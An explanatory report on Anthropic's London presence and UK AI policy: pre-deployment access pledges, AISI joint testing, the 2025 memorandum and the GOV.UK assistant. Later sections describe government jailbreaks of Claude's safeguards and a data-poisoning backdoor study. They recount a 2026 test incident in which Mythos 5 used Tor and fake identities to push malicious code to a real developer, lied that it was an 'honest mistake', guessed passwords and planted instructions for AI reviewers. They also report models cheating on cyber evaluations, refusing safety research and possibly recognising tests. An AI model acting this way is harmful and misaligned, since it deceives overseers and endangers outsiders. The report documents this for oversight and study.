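# Anthropic's London office and its ties to UK AI policy

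## The first London office and the access promises of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic is a Californian artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude family of models. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it (UKTN, *Anthropic expands London team in European push*, 2025). It opened its first London office in 2023. That same year it joined other developers in promising the British government access to its frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Many of the company's dealings with the government since then have concerned that access and how firm the promises were.

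The access is for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. In Britain that body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out its work. Its staff were to assess whether a model helps people commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, and how it might harm society through manipulation or bias. They were also to try to bypass its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests) and look for signs that it could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

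Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, explained to MPs why a state should test AI models itself. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing on 8 November, he argued that private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He also expected competition to reduce the time companies spent on testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, and he doubted that it would spend as long on its next model. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official at the same hearing, worried that companies were "marking their own homework".

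The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. In November ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute and kept the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth. They renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and that Hogarth said its focus had been security from the start. Its earlier work had clearly included social questions too, however.

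The institute has never had the legal power to demand a model, under either of its names. Ministers wrote in the founding paper that it "is not a regulator" and would not "hold responsibility for any release decisions". They conceded that its research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". The arrangement was the same two years later. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote of an "absence of powers of compulsion". A developer that refuses the institute access breaks no British law but may break a promise, so the exact wording of the promises matters.

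### The London office and the pledge of June 2023

By mid-June 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI had recently set up European headquarters in the UK, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. A later AI Directory item on Anthropic's property also dates its first London office to 2023. The government was courting such companies at the time. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister and later an adviser to Anthropic, opened London Tech Week on 12 June by pitching technology founders on investor-friendly taxes, visas for foreign talent and easier stock market listings. He also wanted Britain to become the home of global AI safety regulation.

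The same *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) contained the first promise of access. Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help officials build better evaluations and understand the systems' opportunities and risks. He did not give a deadline, name any models or say how deeply officials could examine a model. A week later, The Next Web wrote in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

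The pledge was weaker than it sounds because it offered early "or" priority access. Early access means access before the public has it. Priority access could mean much less, such as a generous allowance on a model that anyone can already buy. A company that gave the government only that would have kept the pledge as Sunak worded it, and only a flat refusal would clearly have broken it. In the institute's founding paper, ministers described the pledge as "priority access" alone. They also wrote that the companies had made it to the taskforce and that the government "will seek" the same for the institute, so in November 2023 they did not treat the institute's access as already secured.

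Clifford's evidence gave some of the details missing from the speech. The government wanted to test models in the form the public would use. If a company planned to offer a chatbot, officials should be able to test the chatbot, and if customers could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), officials should be able to test that too. The government was not asking for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run a copy. Clifford also described "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any later version of a model. Without it, a tester checking whether a model would help with a weapon might give the company the knowledge the test was meant to protect.

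These terms belonged in access agreements between the institute and each company. Clifford called the agreements hugely complex because of the commercial, security and intellectual property interests involved. In the hearing he spoke of agreements "that we have", but he also told MPs that those with the three laboratories "are being negotiated". At least some of the terms were therefore still open five months after the speech.

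### Bletchley Park: a safety policy and a testing statement

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains that, before the summit, officials encouraged companies to publish their safety policies so that outsiders could see how each was carrying out its voluntary commitments. Anthropic's submission drew on its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023.

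The policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic sets capability thresholds in advance and tests its models against them. If a model crosses one, Anthropic must strengthen its existing protections. In a later list of its commitments, Anthropic defined the thresholds as abilities that would "require stronger safeguards than our current baseline measures provide" and gave two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI research that a model can carry out on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that policies of this type also set conditions for halting development or deployment when a developer cannot manage the risk.

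Releasing a model past a threshold with the old safeguards would fairly clearly breach Anthropic's scaling policy. But Anthropic runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. METR noted that developers may update such documents as they learn more. The thresholds are based on capabilities rather than dates. They govern what Anthropic does with its own models and do not entitle the British government to see them. Anthropic now maintains a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and says the scaling policy "remains our voluntary safety policy".

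The promise that caused the later trouble came on the summit's second day, 2 November 2023, when a smaller group of governments and companies met without China. Its result was a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies present were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Clifford counted nine, presumably taking the two Google entries as one.)

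In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that day, Sunak hailed a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would jointly test the safety of new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". A week later, in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government told the Commons of a joint agreement to have frontier models "tested for safety both before and after they are rolled out".

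The statement itself is more cautious. Participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers collaborating on testing. They acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, and that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. On outside testing, governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations take place "for frontier AI models developed within their countries". Anthropic is an American developer, so on a literal reading this task fell to the US government, which could work with allies "as appropriate". The statement also preserves the right of governments to protect their citizens where a model is merely deployed, but it does not use the word "access" or commit any company to handing anything over.

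The participants' agreement that these external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed" favours the stronger reading. They also shared an ambition to put the session's outcomes into practice together. Releasing a major model without any outside test would be hard to reconcile with that, but the wording would allow a release without a British test. The statement doesn't give a date for the companies either, though it does set the institute a first milestone of having its evaluations ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

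The UK government's press release was closer to the text than Sunak was, describing an agreement that governments "have a role" in making sure that outsiders test the safety of frontier models. Six days after the summit, Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. Within the hour, when the Labour MP Dawn Butler pressed him on what bound the companies, he called it "a non-binding agreement between the parties" and said that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He added that he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

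### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The last of these promises dates from 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic was among the sixteen companies that signed at first, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the commitments as a proposal that has not been enacted.

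*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the summit, summarises the eight commitments, which were directed at the "severe risks" of the most advanced AI. Companies were to "effectively identify, assess and manage risks" when developing and deploying frontier models, to be accountable for doing so safely, and to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". The earlier promises had no timetable, but companies were to report progress on these commitments by a summit in France in early 2025. The commitments added little practical work for Anthropic because it already had a policy of the kind they called for.

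But the Seoul summit added little to the promises of access. The phrase "appropriately transparent" leaves the company to judge what is appropriate, and a developer can be transparent about its methods without giving anyone access to a model. A signatory that published no safety policy would be in breach, but compliance is otherwise hard to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies that twelve developers published after the summit and found their commitments too vague to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

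A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how an alleged breach was handled. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records that when the minister Feryal Clark was asked in July whether Google had complied, she answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She did not say whether Google had done so. In August, sixty parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its pledges by releasing the model without details of its safety testing. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that the company had not given the institute the model before release. The parliamentarians made the accusation in an open letter organised by a campaign group because no body existed to hear complaints about the commitments.

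### The dispute of spring 2024

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced in its third progress report that it had "begun pre-deployment testing for potentially harmful capabilities on advanced AI systems". On 17 April, a month before the Seoul summit, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to confirm that the institute had seen the new models about to come out, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had made the changes the institute requested.

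Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not name the models because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She added that the government expected developers to act on any risks the institute found. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024).

Two days later Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories had not given the access Sunak had announced. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee set out the findings: Google DeepMind had let the institute test its Gemini model before release, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had yet to grant access to any unreleased model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the commitments seemed to have "fallen through". It singled out Anthropic's Claude 3,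 then the most powerful language model available to the public, and noted that Google DeepMind, the only company to have complied, has its headquarters in London.

Politico's account and the institute's are compatible. Access to one company's model would have been enough for the institute to have "begun" pre-deployment testing, and Donelan's answer did not depend on how many developers were taking part. The government never denied the report in these exchanges. In May, a journalist asked DSIT about the missing access and whether voluntary commitments were enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes the department's reply that "the agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves", which did not address the earlier promise of access.

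The committee was not satisfied, and in its report of 28 May, its last before the general election, it warned that a lack of access would, "if true", undermine the institute's mission. It had been unable to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, so it called on the government to do so and to say whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also said that if companies had refused access, ministers should name them and report their reasons for refusing. By then the institute had published results for five models, all of which were already public.

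The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report said a refusal "would represent a contravention of the reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. The MPs cautiously called the agreement "reported", even though they had the published statement. But in the accompanying press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark said without that caution that the summit had produced an agreement under which developers "would submit new models" to the institute. The statement of 2 November contains no such undertaking.

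Anthropic has the stronger case on the published wording. In June 2023 it had promised "early or priority" access, with no date, and it later endorsed a statement that left outside testing to governments, each for the models developed in its own country. Releasing Claude 3 without a prior British test contradicted neither text. But the critics are right that anyone who trusted ministers' statements had good reason to expect the institute to see the model before release. The prime minister had announced, with the companies in the room, that governments and developers would test new models before release, and his representative had told MPs that this meant the models expected in 2024. Claude 3 came out in March of that year.

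Much of the blame for the gap therefore lies with the government, which described a statement of shared aims as though it were a deal. It also had a motive for not pressing the issue afterwards, since an institute that depends on voluntary access risks losing cooperation if it names the companies that withhold it. The access agreements that Clifford described might change this judgement. If Anthropic had signed one by March 2024, and if it covered unreleased models, the company could have been obliged to give the institute access to Claude 3 before release, whatever the public texts contained. Neither side has published such an agreement.

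## What the institute tested and studied with Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 without a British test. When it released its next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June, it announced that the institute had already tested the model and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute. The announcement did not include the results. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI.

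### The joint evaluation of 2024

Much more is public about the upgraded version of the same model, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Both institutes tested it during "a limited period" of access and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. NIST, the US standards agency, published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November, at least four weeks after Anthropic received the results.

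The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Some were questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent, with software tools and a limited number of steps to finish a task. Scientists also watched it work, and machine learning experts tried to jailbreak it, or get it to answer requests it should refuse. For comparison, the institutes also tested the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

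| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine learning model (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Several of these gaps mean little. The American cybersecurity result reflects a difference of one challenge out of 40, and NIST warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. The model's lead in general reasoning is more convincing.

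The British institute did not publish its findings on biology, an area where Anthropic's scaling policy sets thresholds. The American testers found that the model did about as well as its rivals on multiple-choice research questions, but usually much worse than human experts. When they gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts.

Publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers, who also used their own methods, found that they could "routinely" get around them. Anthropic had these findings when it released the model. NIST does not mention any change the company made in response, though it noted that other developers' models had the same weakness and that safeguards are not a developer's only protection against misuse. It called all the results preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

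### Access to the safeguards

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early consultations with the two governments' testers grew into access "at various stages of model development". (CAISI is the new name of the US institute.) The testers received models with full safeguards, models with none and versions in between. In 2023 Matt Clifford had asked for models in the form the public would use, but an unprotected version is more useful for some purposes, because testers can first measure what the model can do and then find out which layer of protection stops it.

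Anthropic also gave testers descriptions of how its safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and detailed rules on which requests the safeguards should block. Testers could see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each attempted attack, so they knew at once whether they were getting closer to bypassing them. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in contact daily. Anthropic did not say how long testers usually have before a release.

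Much of the work concerned Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Testers from both governments examined several versions of it before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They defeated early versions with hidden instructions, disguised requests and automatically refined attacks. Some of these were universal jailbreaks, each of which works for many kinds of harmful request.

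In response to the findings, Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions, and one universal jailbreak led it to "fundamentally restructure" the safeguards instead of blocking that attack alone. No other test described here affected an Anthropic product as clearly. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, though it also had to admit that outsiders had broken its defences. Anthropic credits "government red-teamers", so the British share of the discoveries is unclear. Universal jailbreaks were still a problem in February 2026, when AISI announced an automated technique for producing them against "the best defended systems".

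### Alignment tests and joint research

Tests of a model's abilities and safeguards do not show whether it will misbehave of its own accord. AISI described testing for this as "a significantly harder scientific problem", since the tester has to give the model an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. In November 2025 the institute published the results of such tests on Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

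The institute tested whether models used as coding assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reported no confirmed case of sabotage among four frontier models. However, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. A refusal is visible, unlike sabotage, but it would still be a problem for a company that relied on the model for safety work. AISI reported that in April 2026 it applied an expanded version of the tests to pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

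Anthropic and the institute also worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect training data. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added documents meant to make the models produce gibberish in response to any prompt containing a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. Many had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. AISI said the results, published in October 2025, suggest that such attacks "may be easier than previously believed". But the largest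 model was small by commercial standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. The study did not establish that so few documents could make a frontier model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards.

Anthropic also backs the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems act as intended, which the institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. The institute reported that by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, and it linked the increase to new partners joining. Anthropic had been a partner from the start, so the increase is weak evidence that it gave more. The totals do not show how much of the support came from Anthropic, or how much was money, computing or advice.

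### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release. In the system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities" and said a limited group of partners would use it for cyber defence. The institute had worked with pre-release versions, so its findings may have reached the company before the announcement. It is unclear from Anthropic's stated reason whether they affected the decision.

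AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to combine many steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

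The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the scores may understate what a patient attacker could do with it. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems there, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial ones.

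A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With ten attempts for each version, chance could explain much of the rise from three to six. The scores no longer represent the frontier, because by early December OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

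### The incident of July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The staff running the test found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed the records of all 122 runs, in which seven models had attempted challenges on two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

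Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 in June, though only to invited partners, so this was not a pre-deployment test. Of the 122 runs, Mythos 5 had 43 and went out of bounds in nine, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 and went out of bounds in one. Mythos 5's larger number of runs would explain only some of the difference.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve its challenge by permitted means. It guessed that the target system downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose maintainer had no connection to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used Tor to get round GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainer to urge approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called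 it an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add malicious code again. It also used invented identities to argue for the change. The maintainer never accepted it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

The institute had given the model access to the internet, so the model did not break out of its test environment. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both were normal practice, meant to show the most a model could do. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk with weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Some task instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits.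 That error explains only part of the model's conduct, since the model also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed.

The institute had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it had reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

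The institute made its largest changes to its own methods. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by then the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised its test designs.

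### The two October reports

Anthropic's first public response was mild, saying that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out on 23 October and was much harsher, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. Anthropic also reviewed the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test in six of those runs, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code.

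The institute published a separate study the same day, after exchanging records and findings with Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and edited this summary, inserting up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

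After about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements in place. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use Claude also keep such files. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue, which they took as a sign of "motivated reasoning". Unbiased errors would probably have supported both conclusions. A monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning can therefore miss an attack that the model has justified with arguments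 like these.

The researchers ran a second experiment to test whether the July behaviour was a one-off. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI in 32 per cent, and Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, in 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra usually said, however, that its tools were returning invented results. Before the incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour in its system card as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. That assessment gave little warning of so wide a gap, although the card's tests covered other kinds of behaviour. The true rate for Opus 4.8 could also be higher, because many of its runs ended early for lack of space.

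Anthropic's newer models did far better in the same experiment: 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, XenoSpectrum reported, but the institute could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. They raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. If they behaved better because they suspected a test, they may behave worse in ordinary use.

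The replay of the July incident somewhat supports the institute's caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever carried out an attack in the 100 challenges, but they often continued one when the researchers placed them in the middle of it, even while answering that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never did, and the researchers suspected this was partly because it was aware of the test.

Both explanations could be true, since training can improve a model's conduct and also make it better at recognising a test. To separate them, researchers would need to know how Anthropic trained each model. The institute had access to the models with filters off, the models' full reasoning and the unredacted records of the incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they lacked the training information they needed.

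## The 2025 memorandum, public-sector work and growth in London

On 13 February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the company and DSIT intended to do together. Until then the two had worked together mainly on safety testing. The memorandum added public services, science and economic growth.

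The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is very short and contains no sums of money or deadlines. Under its final clause, it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

### What each side undertook

In the section on public services, Anthropic and the government agree to "explore" how AI tools could improve the way citizens find information and use services online. The government commits to prioritising privacy, public trust and people's needs when it develops such tools. The section does not require Anthropic to build anything or the government to buy anything.

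The wording on security is firmer. DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through the institute to understand the capabilities and risks of AI systems and reduce those risks. This work was already under way, and the memorandum does not mention testing before release. Anthropic could withhold a new model from the institute and still comply with the memorandum, as long as some joint research continued. The final clause would leave in force any separate access agreement the company had signed with the institute.

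In the remaining areas the parties only "intend to deepen" their partnership. They would look for ways to combine Anthropic's technology with British research and data, secure the supply chain for advanced AI, and make the company's tools available to startups and universities. The only specific item is Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations with Claude to estimate how AI is changing work. The government planned to use the index to adapt its workforce policy, though Anthropic had already released it that week.

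The deal was not exclusive. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it was the government's first of this kind and that the government wanted similar partnerships with other leading companies. The government later signed memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One awkwardly worded sentence covers procurement: the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". Presumably this means signing it neither earned Anthropic a contract nor barred it from bidding for one.

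In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. The minister Kanishka Narayan named none in his reply, which Parallel Parliament republished. He mentioned Anthropic's work on an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "dozens" of weaknesses found with the institute's help before releasing their models. Those fixes are substantial, but the institute was already testing Anthropic's models before the memorandum.

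### The announcement and its critics

The UK government announced the memorandum together with the institute's change of name from "safety" to "security". Its press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, presented both as steps towards economic growth and credited the Anthropic deal to a new Sovereign AI unit. The timing made it easy to see a connection, because ministers were narrowing the range of harms the institute would study just as they entered a partnership with a company whose models it tested.

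Meyer put the two decisions in one headline, though he called them separate. He saw the new name as a move towards the Trump administration, since Britain had just joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* offered a similar interpretation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected that the change risked "leaving a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The evidence that Anthropic sought or influenced the change is weak and rests mostly on the timing.

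Kyle (2025) gave the government's answer in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias, and that the institute would still consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's later tests of whether Claude models would sabotage safety research support his second point. But the critics were right that the institute's remit had shrunk on bias, and Kyle's assurance in the press release that its work "won't change" was too strong.

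### The GOV.UK assistant

The most visible result of the partnership is the assistant that Narayan mentioned. Anthropic describes it as an agentic system, meaning it is designed to guide people through government processes as well as answer their questions. It serves job seekers first, offering them career advice, helping them find training, explaining what support they can get and directing them to the right service. It also remembers earlier conversations, so users do not have to start again each time.

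DSIT began looking for a supplier less than six weeks after the memorandum. Its notice of 25 March 2025, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies*, invited early discussions, and the formal tender followed on 18 August. DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) gave companies until 12 September to bid in an open competition, which the department would judge on technical merit. The trade body techUK called the project the government's "most ambitious AI transformation project to date" in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025). In January 2026 the government announced that it had chosen Anthropic.

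DSIT estimated the contract's value at £0, which would mean Anthropic is doing the work for free, although a successful pilot would put it in a strong position to win paid work later. For the government, the pilot is a cheap way to find out whether the technology is reliable enough. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* explains that developers would build the assistant in small stages and test it at each one.

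It is less clear whether the memorandum helped Anthropic win. Formally it did not count, and other companies could bid. But Anthropic writes that it had been "collaborating" with DSIT since the signing on bringing AI into government services, and it calls the assistant "one of the first major outcomes of that work". A rival could fairly ask whether those months of collaboration gave Anthropic a head start, but the collaboration does not prove that the competition was unfair, since DSIT had also invited other frontier developers to talk to it in March.

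Job seekers may give the assistant sensitive information about their health, income or family. Answering for the government in the Lords in February 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra set out the general protections for such pilots (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026). Bidders must comply with data protection law, and departmental data protection officers and security teams oversee the pilots. The government can use break clauses to end a contract, and it will expand a pilot only if users measurably benefit. Anthropic says users control what the assistant remembers and can opt out at any time. Neither account covers how long the assistant keeps a person's history or who at Anthropic can see it.

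Lloyd also said that the government keeps the intellectual property to avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic's engineers are working alongside the Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind GOV.UK, so that civil servants can eventually maintain the system themselves. These measures only partly reduce the dependence, because the assistant runs on Claude and the government still needs that model or a replacement, even if it owns the surrounding software.

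The pilot was running by March 2026. A member of Parliament asked how it had affected user satisfaction, call centre volumes and accuracy. The minister Ian Murray replied on 16 March that the pilot would be "concluding soon" and that GDS would then evaluate it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He gave no figures, and the government does not appear to have published an evaluation by early December. The contract's planned first term ended on 1 October, with a possible extension to April 2027.

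The Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026), issued on 20 November, announced a similar project using the government's own staff. From January 2027, government engineers will spend a year in the Liverpool City Region building tools for young job seekers and their advisers. Ministers have not yet published any evidence that Anthropic's pilot succeeded, but the new project is no sign that it failed, since they may want both.

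### Other public bodies and a university

Claude also powers the latest version of GOV.UK Chat, a separate tool that answers questions from published government guidance. GDS reported in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it accesses Claude through Amazon's cloud platform and can switch to newer models as they appear. Answers in the pilots took 10.7 seconds on average, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*, and GDS planned a wider rollout later in 2026. The pilots may also have used earlier models, so their results may not reflect Claude's performance.

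The choice of Claude prompted a member of the Lords to ask in October 2025 what assessment ministers had made of Anthropic's use of copyrighted works to train the model. According to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), Lloyd replied that GDS recognised the importance of the legal and ethical issues.

The known arrangements outside central government are small. Anthropic gives students at the London School of Economics access to Claude, but mentions this in a single line without giving the terms. Swindon Borough Council uses Claude in a free tool, Simply Readable, which converts complex documents into versions with larger type and supporting pictures for people with learning disabilities. Anthropic cited the tool when it announced the memorandum, so the council had adopted Claude without a national agreement.

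### A larger London office

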